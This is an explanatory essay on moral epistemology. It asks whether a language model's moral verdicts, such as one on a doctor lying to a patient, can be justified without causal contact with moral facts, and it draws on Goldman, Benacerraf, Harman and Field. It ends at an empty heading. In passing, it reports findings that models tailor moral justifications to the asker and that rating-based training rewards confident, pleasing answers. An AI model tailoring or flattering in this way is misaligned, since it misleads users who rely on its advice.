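# Can an AI system's moral verdicts be justified without causal contact with moral facts?

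## What is being asked, and of whom

Moral epistemology studies how people can know, or reasonably believe, that something is right or wrong. For most of its history it dealt only with humans, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now make moral judgements too, usually with supporting arguments. An old puzzle about human moral judgements therefore applies to theirs as well. Many philosophers hold that moral facts do not cause anything. If they are right, no moral fact ever shaped a model's output, which raises the question of why that output should be any guide to moral facts.

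Suppose a user asks a model whether a doctor may lie to a patient about a fatal diagnosis. The patient is competent, meaning that she can understand her situation and make her own decisions about it. The model answers that the lie is wrong, and gives three premises:

1. The lie takes from the patient decisions that are hers.
2. Taking such decisions from someone is wrong unless it prevents grave harm to others.
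3. No such harm is at stake.

A *moral verdict* is an output that calls an act, a policy or a state of affairs right, wrong, good or bad.

Most American doctors would now agree with the verdict. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics (*Withholding Information from Patients*, 2022), even keeping information from a patient without her knowledge or consent is unacceptable outside certain emergencies. *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients* (Aljubran, 2010) collects surveys from a time when trained doctors mostly did the opposite and thought they were being kind. Of 219 Chicago physicians who answered one in 1961, 90 percent said they generally did not tell patients their diagnosis. In a 1960 survey of 5,000 physicians, only 16 percent said they always told. Keeping quiet is not quite lying, but a doctor who does so will sooner or later face a direct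 question.

### Three questions about one answer

The verdict raises three questions: whether it is true, whether the system is justified in it (if the system has beliefs at all), and whether a person who reads it is justified in accepting it. The first is a matter for medical ethics. This report is about the other two.

Whether a moral verdict is true is a separate question from whether it is justified. A program that printed "wrong" in reply to every question about doctors would get this one right without being justified. A medical student in Chicago in 1961, told by every teacher she respected that kindness required silence, may have been justified in believing it, though mistaken. *Moral Testimony Only Goes So Far* (2019) makes the general argument that if people can gain moral knowledge by taking someone's word, they can also gain justified moral beliefs that are false.

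The reader's justification can also differ from the system's. If she goes through the three premises, finds each of them convincing and sees that the conclusion follows, it hardly matters whether the premises came from the model or from a note in a library book. But if she skips the argument and takes the model's word, her justification depends on whether the model is trustworthy.

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research suggesting that people can perceive models' moral advice as equal to, or better than, that of professional ethicists, which makes it tempting to take a model's word. It also reviews evidence that models adapt their moral justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. If a model adapts its advice to the reader, the reader's good impression is weak evidence that the advice is right.

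### Whether the system has to believe anything

People disagree about whether a language model believes what it outputs. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that it does not. A model learns to predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the paper, any beliefs it has are therefore about statistical correlations between tokens, not about doctors or patients.

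*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests models on 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, spotting the hidden enemy in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, Smolin and Wilder gave a model 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They then tried to predict some of the model's responses from the others, using a single number per case to represent the model's degree of belief. For highly capable models, the predictions put the actual responses in the right order roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate. This is decent evidence that capable models have something that works like beliefs about factual matters such as kidney disease. It is weaker evidence that they have anything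 similar about wrongness, since every question in the study concerned a fact that someone could later look up.

There are positions in between. David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes the models as "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". These terms let people discuss what a model is disposed to do without first deciding whether it has a mind. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, is more demanding and denies that current models reason morally at all, arguing that they merely predict the next token and cannot derive the principles they should follow. That argument seems too quick, because "predicts the next token" describes the task and leaves open what a system can work out while doing it.

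We can ask whether an AI system's outputs are justified without settling whether it has beliefs. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, proposes to assess outputs by asking whether the system had grounds for them, without assuming anything about its mental states. If a chatbot with no access to shipping data tells a customer that her package arrives on Tuesday, we can see that the assertion is unjustified without a theory of machine minds. People already treat outputs this way. They check them for truth, challenge them, accept corrections from them and cite them as sources, as Petruzella (2025) points out in *The Inconsistency Critique*. Even the sceptical argument about meaning is compatible with this. According to the abstract of another version of the paper that makes this argument, *The Outputs of LLMs are Meaningless*, people can use the outputs to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge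 whether or not the outputs mean anything.

An AI system may have no beliefs, but "justified" can still apply to its verdicts in a conditional sense. A verdict is justified if someone who reached it from the same information by the same steps would be reasonable in believing it. These must be the steps that actually produced the verdict, which may differ from the reasoning the system displays.

DeVilling is pessimistic about how models do by this standard, arguing that training on human ratings rewards confident, pleasing answers over well-grounded ones. He may well be right about packages. The doctor case differs in one respect, because there is no moral database for the model to consult. If the model lacks access to the moral facts, it is not obvious that anyone else has it.

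### Justified, valid, sound, reliable

*Justification* is what makes a belief or verdict reasonable to hold, whether or not it amounts to knowledge. Knowledge also requires that the belief be true, and not by the wrong sort of luck. Joshua Schechter's *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism* adapts an example from Roderick Chisholm. Someone sees a sheep-shaped thing in a distant field and concludes that there is a sheep there. She is looking at a sculpture, but there happens to be a real sheep in the field too. Her belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge. A moral verdict could likewise be justified and true without being knowledge, so doubting whether a model *knows* that the lie is wrong does not settle whether its verdict is justified.

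An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are in fact true. (Logicians also call a proof system sound when it derives only what follows from its axioms.) The model's argument is valid. Write T(x) for "x takes from someone decisions that are hers", H(x) for "x prevents grave harm to others", W(x) for "x is wrong", and *a* for the lie. The premises are then

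T(*a*); for every x, if T(x) and not H(x), then W(x); not H(*a*)

and W(*a*) follows. Anyone can check this without an opinion on medical ethics.

A Chicago doctor in 1961 could also have given a valid argument: a doctor may tell any lie that spares a dying patient despair; this lie spares her despair; so the doctor may tell it. According to Aljubran, fear that the truth would destroy the patient's hope was one of the main reasons for silence at the time. The two arguments have contradictory conclusions, so at most one is sound, and we can't tell which by logic alone.

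*Reliability* is a property of the process that produces a verdict. A process is reliable if it tends to give true answers in the domain where people use it. A model might do well on questions about lying to patients and badly on the ethics of war. How often a process must be right to count as reliable is debatable. Schechter sets a low standard for human moral beliefs, counting them as reliable if they are true considerably more often than chance would predict.

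Contradictions are one sign that a process falls short. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) gave three small open models (7 to 20 billion parameters) sets of questions about the same moral scenario, keeping the ethical theory fixed within each set and varying the framing. They then translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78 percent, depending on the theory and the scenario. When two answers really contradict each other, at least one is false, whatever the moral facts are. But the framings also shifted the moral tension slightly, so a few of the apparent contradictions may come from answers to different questions. The models are also much weaker than the best available.

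### What a moral fact might be

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If realism is right, the Chicago doctors could all have agreed that the lie was permissible and still been wrong.

*Non-naturalism* is the form of moral realism that says moral facts are something over and above natural facts, the facts science studies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Non-Naturalism*, Michael Ridge treats G. E. Moore's 1903 account of goodness as the standard example. Moore held that someone could know every natural fact about an act, including how much pleasure it produces, and still sensibly ask whether it is good.

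*Naturalist realism* is the view that moral facts are natural facts. The usual simplified example is that goodness is the same thing as pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) notes that most naturalists think moral facts help explain what happens in the world, much as facts about inflation do.

Other philosophers make moral facts depend on attitudes. A relativist might say that the lie's wrongness consists in breaking the standards of the patient's society, and a constructivist that it consists in breaking rules people would accept after suitable reflection. Two related views do without moral facts of the realist's kind. Expressivists hold that a moral sentence expresses an attitude instead of reporting a fact, and error theorists hold that moral sentences are meant to report facts but always fail, because there are no moral facts.

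In *Making Metaethics Work for AI*, Klincewicz and Frank (2018) suggest that if naturalism is true, an AI moral adviser would be like a microscope, revealing moral facts that people cannot see unaided. If there are no moral facts independent of human minds, it would be more like an automated food critic. Neither comparison fits non-naturalism. A microscope works because light travels from the specimen to the lens, but most non-naturalists think that moral properties such as wrongness have no causal effects.

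*Causal inertness* is the thesis that moral facts cause nothing, including beliefs and outputs. Schechter thinks it plausibly follows from non-naturalism, however one draws the line between natural and non-natural. Ridge is more cautious, because philosophers have drawn that line in many ways and only some of them make non-natural properties inert by definition. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2012) cites inertness as part of the reason that explaining how moral beliefs are justified looks especially hard for non-naturalists.

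The lie has plenty of effects. It may leave the patient without time to settle her affairs, and her family may never trust the hospital again. People's beliefs about the lie also have effects. They lead people to write complaints and codes of ethics, and some of that writing ends up in the text on which companies train models. The thesis is only that the lie's wrongness, a further fact, has no effects.

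### Three claims that cannot all be true

The puzzle about the model's verdict is a conflict between three claims, each of which has something going for it.

1. Moral facts cause nothing.
2. Justified belief about a subject needs causal contact with the facts of that subject.
3. Some moral verdicts are justified.

These three claims can't all be true: moral facts cause nothing, a moral verdict is justified only if whoever makes it has causal contact with moral facts, and some moral verdicts are justified. If the first two are true, nobody has the contact that justification requires, so no moral verdict is justified.

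The middle claim is the *causal requirement*. It is natural for astronomy or gossip, where a belief that no relevant fact influenced looks like a guess. "Contact" has to include indirect contact, or nobody would have justified beliefs about ancient Rome. The claim also has to be about the facts of a subject in general, because a justified belief can be false, and a false belief has no matching fact that could have caused it. Philosophers have more often imposed the requirement on knowledge, so imposing it on justification, as here, is a stronger claim.

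Each of the main positions gets out of the conflict by giving something up.

| Position | What it gives up | How the doctor verdict could still be justified |
|---|---|---|
| Non-naturalist realism | The causal requirement | By the quality of the reasoning, without contact |
| Naturalist realism | Causal inertness | Through contact with the natural facts that wrongness consists in |
| Relativism and some constructivism | Causal inertness | Through contact with the attitudes that wrongness depends on |
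| Expressivism | The assumption that a verdict reports a fact | As an attitude that someone can defend with reasons |
| Error theory and scepticism about justification | The claim that some moral verdicts are justified | It could not be |

A few of these entries are simplified. Some constructivists locate moral facts in what ideally rational people *would* agree to, and it is not clear that a fact about a merely possible agreement causes anything, so these constructivists, like the non-naturalists, may have to reject the causal requirement. Expressivists can keep the word "justified", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* allows, but they need to explain what justifies an attitude that does not represent anything. Scepticism, as Sinnott-Armstrong (2024) uses the word in *Moral Skepticism*, covers a family of views. Some of them deny moral knowledge without denying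 justified moral belief, and those do not resolve the conflict.

None of the three claims is specific to machines. If moral facts are causally inert, they never affected the Chicago doctors or the people who wrote the AMA's code, any more than they affected the model. A critic who calls the model's verdict worthless because wrongness did not help cause it has to say the same about her own verdict.

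If naturalism is true, humans and AI systems are less alike in their contact with moral facts. A doctor who has sat with patients after they discovered a lie has encountered some of the facts that make lying wrong, while the model has only text by people who encountered them. But text can provide indirect contact with facts, as it does for our beliefs about ancient Rome, so this looks like a difference of degree.

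A non-naturalist who wants to treat the AI's verdict as justified has the harder task. She has to explain how reasoning can justify a belief about facts that have never causally affected the reasoner. Her favourite precedent is arithmetic, where a calculator shows 12 for 7 + 5 although no number has ever had a causal effect on it.

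## Why causal contact was thought necessary

Philosophers arrived at the causal requirement by thinking about physical things such as cars, vases and volcanoes, and it works well for those. Arithmetic is an easy counterexample, because children know that 7 + 5 is 12 even though numbers have no more causal effect on them than on calculators.

### Goldman's causal theory

Goldman (1967), in *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, tried to repair the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, which Edmund Gettier had attacked in 1963. In a version of Gettier's example, Smith has very strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford, because Jones has had one for years and has just offered him a ride in one. Smith has no idea where another friend, Brown, is, but he picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones no longer owns a Ford and was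 driving a rental, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge.

Goldman argued that Smith lacks knowledge because Brown's being in Barcelona made the belief true but played no part in causing Smith to believe it. If Smith had read a letter from Brown postmarked Barcelona, he would have known. Goldman therefore proposed that a person knows that *p* if and only if the fact that *p* is causally connected, in an "appropriate" way, with the person's believing that *p*. Appropriate connections include perception, memory, and a chain of causes that the believer reconstructs correctly through inferences her evidence supports.

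The theory gives the right answer in a wide range of cases. A woman correctly believes there is a vase in front of her, but a hologram of a different vase blocks her view of it. She doesn't see the real vase, because it plays no part in producing her belief. A traveller finds old lava around a mountain and concludes that it erupted centuries ago. If the lava came from the eruption, she knows that the mountain erupted. But suppose someone cleared all that lava away, and a century later someone else who had never heard of the eruption put lava there to make it look as if there had been one. Her conclusion is still true and her evidence looks the same, but she doesn't know that the mountain erupted.

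These are good reasons to think that knowledge of cars and volcanoes needs a causal link, but poor reasons to think that justification does. Smith and the traveller are reasonable in what they believe, which is why Gettier's example was a problem for the old definition of knowledge. So a belief can be justified without a causal link to the fact that makes it true. The cases leave open only the weaker claim that a justified believer needs some contact with the subject of the belief, as Smith has from seeing Jones in a Ford.

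### The future, generalisations and arithmetic

Suppose Bob tells a friend on Monday that he will go to the cinema on Friday. She believes him, and he goes. If anyone knows anything about the future, she knew on Monday where he would be on Friday, but his trip can't have caused her belief, because it happened later.

Goldman anticipated that knowledge of the future would be a problem for a causal theory, and he counted a common cause as enough of a connection between a belief and a fact. In his example, a man tells someone on Sunday that he will go downtown on Monday. The man's intention causes both the trip and the listener's belief that he will go. If the man changes his mind and kidnappers then force him downtown at gunpoint, the belief is still true, but the listener didn't know he would go, because the intention no longer explains the trip.

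Schechter argues that knowledge of the future defeats the causal requirement, because I can know that tomorrow's newspaper will exist without having any causal connection to it. His example refutes a strict version of the requirement, on which the thing known must act on the knower. Goldman's version probably allows for such knowledge, since the publisher's routine causes both the belief and the newspaper.

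Common causes don't help a non-naturalist, though. Bob's intention can cause both a belief and a trip to the cinema, but on the usual non-naturalist view nothing causes the basic moral facts. On that view, no event made cruelty wrong, so no event could have caused both its wrongness and people's beliefs about it.

Generalisations gave Goldman more trouble. Someone who has seen George, John and Oscar die infers that all men are mortal. She knows this, but it is hard to see how a fact about all men could cause her belief. Goldman answers with the principle that if x is logically related to y, and y causes z, then x causes z. The generalisation is logically related to the three deaths, which cause the belief, so it counts as a cause too.

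This uses the word "cause" very broadly. The generalisation covers people who are not yet born, whose deaths have caused nothing. Goldman also sets no limit on which logical relations count. On a common definition, one statement follows from another if it could not be false while the other was true. A truth that could not have been false then follows from everything, so 7 + 5 = 12 follows from the fact that there is lava on the hill, and would count as a cause of whatever the lava causes. So would "cruelty is wrong", if that is a necessary truth, as many realists believe. Goldman plainly didn't intend this. But without some limit the requirement excludes no necessary truth, and a limit that admits the generalisation about mortality but excludes moral truths would need an argument.

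Goldman confined his causal theory to empirical propositions, so it didn't have to account for arithmetic. He thought the traditional definition of knowledge was adequate for non-empirical propositions. According to Schechter, defenders of the causal theory exempted a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge that doesn't rest on experience, because they could see that the theory would otherwise rule out nearly all of it. Using Goldman's theory against a moral verdict therefore requires showing that the moral principles behind the verdict are empirical, which many non-naturalists would deny.

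### Benacerraf's dilemma

Benacerraf (1973), in *Mathematical Truth*, refused to give mathematics special treatment. He argued that an account of knowledge which covers medium-sized objects and fails for more theoretical matters may be wrong about the medium-sized objects too. He asked his readers to compare two sentences:

- There are at least three large cities older than New York.
- There are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

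A perfect number is the sum of its smaller divisors. For example, 28 is 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14.

1. The sentences have the same form, so they should be true in the same sort of way. Certain cities make one of them true, and certain numbers make the other true.
2. Numbers, as people normally conceive of them, are beyond the reach of the senses and of any other well-understood way of finding things out.
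3. To know that a sentence is true, a person must stand in some causal relation to the things it is about.
4. Nobody stands in such a relation to numbers, so nobody knows that there are at least three perfect numbers greater than 17.

But people do know this, since 28, 496 and 8,128 are examples. So we must reject at least one of the assumptions, and Benacerraf thought that every existing way of doing so had a serious drawback.

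One response is that a mathematical sentence is true because it follows from certain axioms, not because of facts about numbers. Knowledge then becomes easy to explain, because people can check proofs. But someone who equates truth with provability still has to explain why being provable is a way of being *true*. Benacerraf remarks that one could attach the word "true" to sentences by any rule, for instance to those containing an even number of horseshoes (a logical symbol for "if ... then").

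The logician Kurt Gödel accepted that mathematical objects exist and argued that people have something like a perception of them. His evidence was that the axioms "force themselves upon us as being true". Benacerraf replied that the comparison with perception has little content until someone explains how this faculty is connected to its objects. We have at least the beginnings of such an explanation for eyesight, and it is causal.

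His argument for the causal step relies on examples of ordinary objects. If Hermione knows that the black thing in her hand is a truffle, then normally its being a truffle helps to explain why she believes it. When we doubt that someone knows something, even though it is true and she reasons well, we often argue that she could not have got the evidence. This describes disputes about truffles well, but it is much less convincing for arithmetic, where nobody challenges a sum by arguing that the other person was in the wrong place to get the evidence.

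The moral version of the argument replaces the perfect numbers with, say, the wrong acts recorded in a doctor's file. If a non-naturalist account of wrongness is right and knowledge requires causal contact with the facts, no one can know that the file records three wrong acts. A relativist about morality resembles the mathematician who equates truth with provability. The relativist can find out fairly easily whether an act breaks a society's standards, but will find it hard to explain why being wrong is just a matter of breaking them.

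### Harman and the burning cat

Benacerraf's argument is about knowledge, and a verdict can be justified without being knowledge. Gilbert Harman's argument is a greater threat to the model's verdict about the doctor because it is about evidence.

Harman (1977), in *Ethics and observation*, describes a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." A reasonable explanation of his thought is that a proton went through the chamber and caused the trail. If his training and expectations alone explained the thought equally well, it would not be evidence of a proton.

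Harman then imagines someone who turns a corner, sees some children set fire to a cat, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. We can explain her thought by what she saw and her moral sensibility, and don't seem to need to assume that the act really is wrong. Her reaction therefore looks like evidence about her rather than about wrongness. Harman considers the possibility that the children burn the cat *because* it is wrong, which would make wrongness part of the explanation. He answers that what moves them is their belief that it is wrong.

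The argument carries over easily to a language model. An engineer explaining why the model called the doctor's lie wrong would cite the prompt, the training text and the numerical settings that training produced, but not the wrongness of the lie.

Harman also denies that ethics can be defended by comparing it to mathematics. Numbers don't affect our senses, but physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly. Nobody seems to need basic moral principles to explain what they observe. This is a problem for anyone who defends a machine's moral verdicts by comparing the machine to a calculator, because arithmetic has support from the sciences that ethics appears to lack.

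How damaging this is depends on Harman's explicit assumption that we can have evidence for a kind of hypothesis only if such hypotheses sometimes help to explain what we observe. Harman thinks this is too strong as stated, because we can have evidence for claims about the average American even though they never explain anything we observe about a particular American. Moral facts might be similar if they reduce to facts that do explain things. The assumption also faces a problem when applied to itself. It is a claim about what counts as evidence and doesn't obviously explain any observation, so anyone who accepts it needs some other ground for it. A non-naturalist can ask why moral principles can't have that other kind of ground too.

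Some naturalists reject Harman's contrast. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) summarises a reply by the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon, who argues that moral facts do explain things. People talk as if they do, for example when they say that the injustice of slavery helped bring about the campaigns against it. Even if people's *belief* in the injustice caused the campaigns, as Harman could repeat, the suffering of enslaved people helped cause that belief. If the injustice partly consists in that suffering, it is part of the explanation.

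### Knowledge without the causal link

By 1976 Goldman had given up the causal requirement himself. *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (Goldman 1976) still explains knowledge by the causal processes that produce or sustain a belief, but it no longer requires the fact believed to be causally connected with the belief. This change matters for moral verdicts because such a theory can assess the reasoning that causes a person or a machine to reach a verdict, even if wrongness is not among the causes.

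A causal link isn't sufficient for knowledge either. Schechter describes a variant of the sheep example in which the sculpture in the field is modelled on the real sheep. The real sheep is then a cause of the onlooker's belief that there is a sheep in the field, but the onlooker still doesn't know that there is one.

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge* (2022) that critics of moral realism have not kept up with theories of knowledge. None of the main current theories requires a causal connection, so moral facts would not be unknowable merely because they cause nothing. Williamson favours a theory on which knowledge requires *safety*, roughly that the believer is not in a situation close to one of false belief. Someone who correctly believes that it is wrong to torture a political prisoner is not typically close to believing such a thing falsely,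 so her belief can be safe whether or not wrongness causes anything. Most philosophers take knowledge to include justification, so if she has moral knowledge without causal contact, she also has justification without it.

Williamson adds that nobody has shown that moral properties have no effects. Most effects have many causes, some more general than others. If the physical details of a cruel act had been slightly different, it would still have been wrong and onlookers would still have thought so. The belief that the act was wrong may therefore correlate more closely with its wrongness than with any exact physical description of it, and on some views of causation that makes wrongness the better candidate for a cause.

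This second argument seems weaker. It works only where people's beliefs already match the moral facts, so it can't establish that they match. The Chicago doctors of 1961, for example, thought silence was kind whether or not it was wrong. The rival cause also doesn't have to be described in exact physical terms. "A deception that deprives someone of an important choice" is as general as "wrong", and it describes something natural. If justification doesn't need causal contact, a non-naturalist can do without the argument and accept that moral facts have no effects.

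### Field's replacement

The causal theory lost its supporters, but the worry about mathematics survived because the philosopher Hartry Field restated it without the theory. He was arguing against platonism, the view that mathematics describes abstract objects which exist independently of us. According to *Reassessing the Epistemological Challenge to Mathematical Platonism* (Melanson, 2011), in the 1989 version of his argument Field challenged platonists to explain how we could be reliable about such objects. If no explanation seems possible, that tends to undermine belief in the objects, whatever other reasons we have for believing in them.

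The challenge can be stated without the word "know". Field uses the schema "if mathematicians accept 'p', then p". When actual mathematical claims replace "p", nearly every instance is true, at least according to the platonist. Such a regular match between what people accept and what is true calls for an explanation. Balaguer (1995) quotes Field's comparison with someone who claims that nearly all his beliefs about daily events in a remote village in Nepal are true, although no mechanism connects him with the village. We would not believe him, however we defined knowledge.

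Field's demand for an explanation of the match between beliefs and facts keeps what was persuasive in the original worry. Causally inert facts can't have shaped the beliefs, and the realist can't say that the beliefs shaped the facts, since she holds that the facts are independent of what anyone thinks. That rules out the two most obvious explanations. However, Field doesn't require the explanation to be causal. Beliefs about inert facts fail Goldman's requirement at once, unless such facts are exempt, but they fail Field's only if every attempt at an explanation fails.

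His version also bears on justification. Someone may begin with good reasons for her beliefs, but learning that their accuracy would be inexplicable gives her a reason to doubt them. Schechter, who finds most epistemic objections to moral realism unpersuasive, considers this one by far the most pressing. In *Our Reliability Is in Principle Explainable*, Baras (2020) notes that philosophers have extended the challenge from mathematics to normative facts and logic, and argues that our reliability can in principle be explained. Others, most prominently Sharon Street, object that the accuracy of our moral beliefs would be a coincidence if moral realism were true.

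If a language model's moral verdicts are mostly true, that may be because it learned from people whose moral beliefs are mostly true. But those people's accuracy still needs explaining. Similarly, copying a man's accurate opinions about Nepal from his diary would not explain how he came to be right.

One attempt to give the non-naturalist an explanation resembles Goldman's treatment of the future. *Moral Intuitions, Moral Perceptions, and Moral Dilemmas* (Killoren 2012) proposes a "Fork Model" in which we recognise certain natural facts, our recognition produces a moral intuition, and the same facts make the intuition true. In the doctor's case, the lie takes a decision from the patient. An observer notices this and finds the lie wrong, and this is also what makes it wrong. The intuition and the wrongness both depend on one natural fact, much as Bob's trip and his friend's belief both result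 from his intention. However, the fact about the patient *makes* the lie wrong without causing its wrongness.

The Fork Model shows how a verdict about a particular case can be connected with a causally inert moral fact, but only for someone who responds to the right features. A Chicago doctor in 1961 noticed that silence spared a patient despair, and this convinced him that silence was permissible. If sparing despair were enough to justify silence, the same feature would have both made silence permissible and caused his conviction, as the model requires. The model does not explain why anyone should be responding to the features that matter, which is a question about general moral principles.

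### Contact through data

The difficulty shrinks if moral facts are natural facts, because natural facts have effects. Suppose the wrongness of lying to patients consists in the harm it does. A system with hospital records could then be in causal contact with wrongness in the same sense that an economist is in contact with inflation. It might learn how many patients found out anyway, how many put off making a will, and how many stopped trusting their doctors. The causal chain from these harms to the system's verdict may be long, but Goldman's theory allows that.

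*Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems* (Frank and Klincewicz, 2016) suggests that if moral properties have effects, a machine could detect effects that people are not sensitive enough to notice. It could also be free of distortions such as scope insensitivity, the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows.

However, people can't learn which facts make an act wrong just by having causal contact with those facts. The Chicago doctors had more contact with dying patients than most people will ever have. They saw the fear and the false hope at first hand, and most of them still kept quiet, because they lacked the right view of which facts mattered. A model with a million patient records would be in the same position. It should study the records of distress if wrongness consists in causing distress, but those records may mislead it if wrongness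 consists in taking away people's choices.

Causal contact is even easier to establish if moral facts depend on attitudes. For a relativist, moral facts are facts about a society's standards, and a language model has learned from a vast amount of text in which people state, apply and argue about their standards. The difficulty is identifying the relevant attitudes. Medical writing from across the twentieth century contains both the rule of silence and the rule of candour, and a system that averaged them would not describe any society's standards.

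Some constructivists appeal to a merely possible agreement, which a system cannot have causal contact with. But people's present values do exist, and they help determine what those people would accept on reflection. A system could learn about these values from surveys and arguments, and infer the agreement from them. Bob's friend does something similar when he infers a trip to the cinema from Bob's intention, although a causal theory would have to be extended again to cover an agreement that never happens.

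### The moral microscope

Klincewicz and Frank compare a realist machine to a microscope, which is most natural on these views, and above all on naturalism. People build microscopes to see things nobody has seen before, so the machine would be most valuable when its verdicts surprised us. Klincewicz and Frank warn that we would have no obvious way to assess such verdicts. If the machine's advice conflicts with a moral norm that everyone accepts, the advice may be a discovery or a mistake. People who follow mistaken advice could act worse than if they had never consulted the machine.

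A biologist can check what a real microscope shows by looking at something whose structure she already knows, or by examining the same specimen with a different kind of instrument. A chemist whose theory predicts that a molecule has certain properties can run an experiment to test for them. Klincewicz and Frank think that such experiments are harder to conceive in ethics and more controversial. In their earlier paper, they say that we could check the machine's answers only against our other values, principles and judgements about cases, which a real moral discovery might require us to revise.

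The warning is fair, but it doesn't apply equally to every part of a verdict. Suppose a hospital uses the machine, and its verdict is that doctors should give a full diagnosis even to patients who have asked not to hear it, because patients who don't know make choices they bitterly regret. The hospital can check whether patients do regret those choices, whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and whether rewording the question reverses the verdict. But no record of patients' regrets will settle whether preventing regret justifies overriding a person's wish not to know. The hospital would have to judge that by argument, however good the machine's causal contact with the patients had been.

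## How a computer gets arithmetic right without contact with numbers

A pocket calculator shows 1957 for 19 × 103. The display has only physical causes, such as a finger, a battery and some transistors. If numbers are abstract objects that cause nothing, they had no influence on it. But the answer is right, and nobody thinks it is right by luck. We can explain the calculator's success without citing a causal link with numbers.

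### From the keys to the display

The calculator first turns the two numerals into patterns of voltages. In a simple binary machine, a high voltage on a wire stands for 1 and a low voltage for 0. Each place in a binary numeral is worth twice the place to its right, so 19 is 10011 (16 + 2 + 1) and 103 is 1100111 (64 + 32 + 4 + 2 + 1). Many pocket calculators encode each decimal digit separately, but the principle is the same.

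Writing a 0 at the end of a binary numeral doubles its value, just as writing a 0 at the end of a decimal numeral multiplies its value by ten. Since 19 is 16 + 2 + 1, the machine can multiply 103 by 19 by adding 103 shifted left four places, 103 shifted left one place, and 103 itself.

| Step | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| 103 × 1 | 1100111 | 103 |
| 103 × 2 | 11001110 | 206 |
| 103 × 16 | 11001110000 | 1648 |
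| Total | 11110100101 | 1957 |

A row of small circuits called full adders does the adding, with one circuit for each column. A full adder receives a digit from each of two numerals, *a* and *b*, and a carry *c* from the column to its right. It produces a digit of the answer, *s*, and a new carry, *c′*, such that

a + b + c = 2c′ + s.

If all three inputs are 1, for example, they add up to 3, so the circuit writes 1 and carries 1. The inputs have only eight combinations, so an engineer can check them all. After the addition, another circuit converts the pattern 11110100101 into the lit segments that people read as 1957.

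### Why the answer is right

An eight-digit calculator accepts about ten thousand trillion pairs of numbers, far too many to test. Its designers can instead prove that the method works for every pair.

If we number the columns 0, 1, 2 and so on from the right, a 1 in column *i* is worth 2ⁱ. The full adder in that column ensures that aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ = 2cᵢ₊₁ + sᵢ. We can multiply this equation by 2ⁱ and add up the equations for all the columns. Each carry from one column to the next then adds the same amount to both sides, so it cancels. If nothing carries into the first column or out of the last, this leaves A + B = S, where A and B are the input numbers and S is the output number.

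The same idea gives a general definition of a correct calculator. Let *e* be the code that turns numbers into voltages, *P* the physical process inside the machine, and *d* the code that turns the final voltages back into a number. The machine multiplies correctly if, for all numbers *m* and *n* within its range,

d(P(e(m), e(n))) = m × n.

A computer's designers need two kinds of reason to believe that it multiplies correctly. They have a proof that a certain rule for handling 1s and 0s always yields the product, and physics and laboratory tests indicate that the circuits follow that rule. Voltages cause other voltages, and if the circuits follow the rule, the proof guarantees that the final voltages encode the right number.

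Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who has used this sum as a model for moral thinking, imagines a cosmic ray hitting the calculator and making it show 1959. Flipping one binary digit is enough, because 1959 in binary is 11110100111. The damaged calculator still obeys the laws of physics. We call 1959 a mistake because we wanted the machine to multiply and it did something else.

This account assumes that the designers know arithmetic. They have no more causal contact with numbers than the calculator does, so the account explains how machines get their accuracy from people, but not how people became accurate. It therefore doesn't answer Field's challenge to explain why mathematicians' beliefs match the facts. In practice few people worry about this, because everyone agrees on the rules of multiplication, and a doubter can lay out 19 rows of 103 pebbles and count them.

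### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker is a program that does for theorems in general what a calculator does for sums. It works on formal proofs. In *The Crucial Role of Proof*, Womack (1993) defends the traditional definition of a formal proof as a sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule.

Suppose line 4 of a proof is "A" and line 9 is "if A then B". A standard rule called modus ponens allows "B" as a later line. To check that step, the program only has to compare strings of symbols. The part of line 9 between "if" and "then" must match line 4, and the part after "then" must match the new line. The meaning of A and B doesn't matter, so they could be about prime numbers or about lying to patients.

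The reason to trust such a program is a soundness theorem. It states that if the system derives a sentence φ from a set of axioms Γ, then φ is true under every interpretation that makes all the axioms true. Logicians write this as

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊨ φ.

The proof of soundness goes through a derivation line by line. Suppose the axioms are true. The first line is an axiom, so it is true. Each later line is either an axiom or follows by a rule from earlier lines, and logicians have shown that none of the rules leads from truths to a falsehood. So every line is true.

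The theorem doesn't imply that the axioms are true or rule out a bug in the program. Because bugs are possible, developers of proof checkers try to keep the part that does the final checking small enough for other people to inspect. Gödel showed that a consistent system strong enough for basic arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so a proof of its soundness has to use assumptions that go beyond the system.

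### The local smoothing proof

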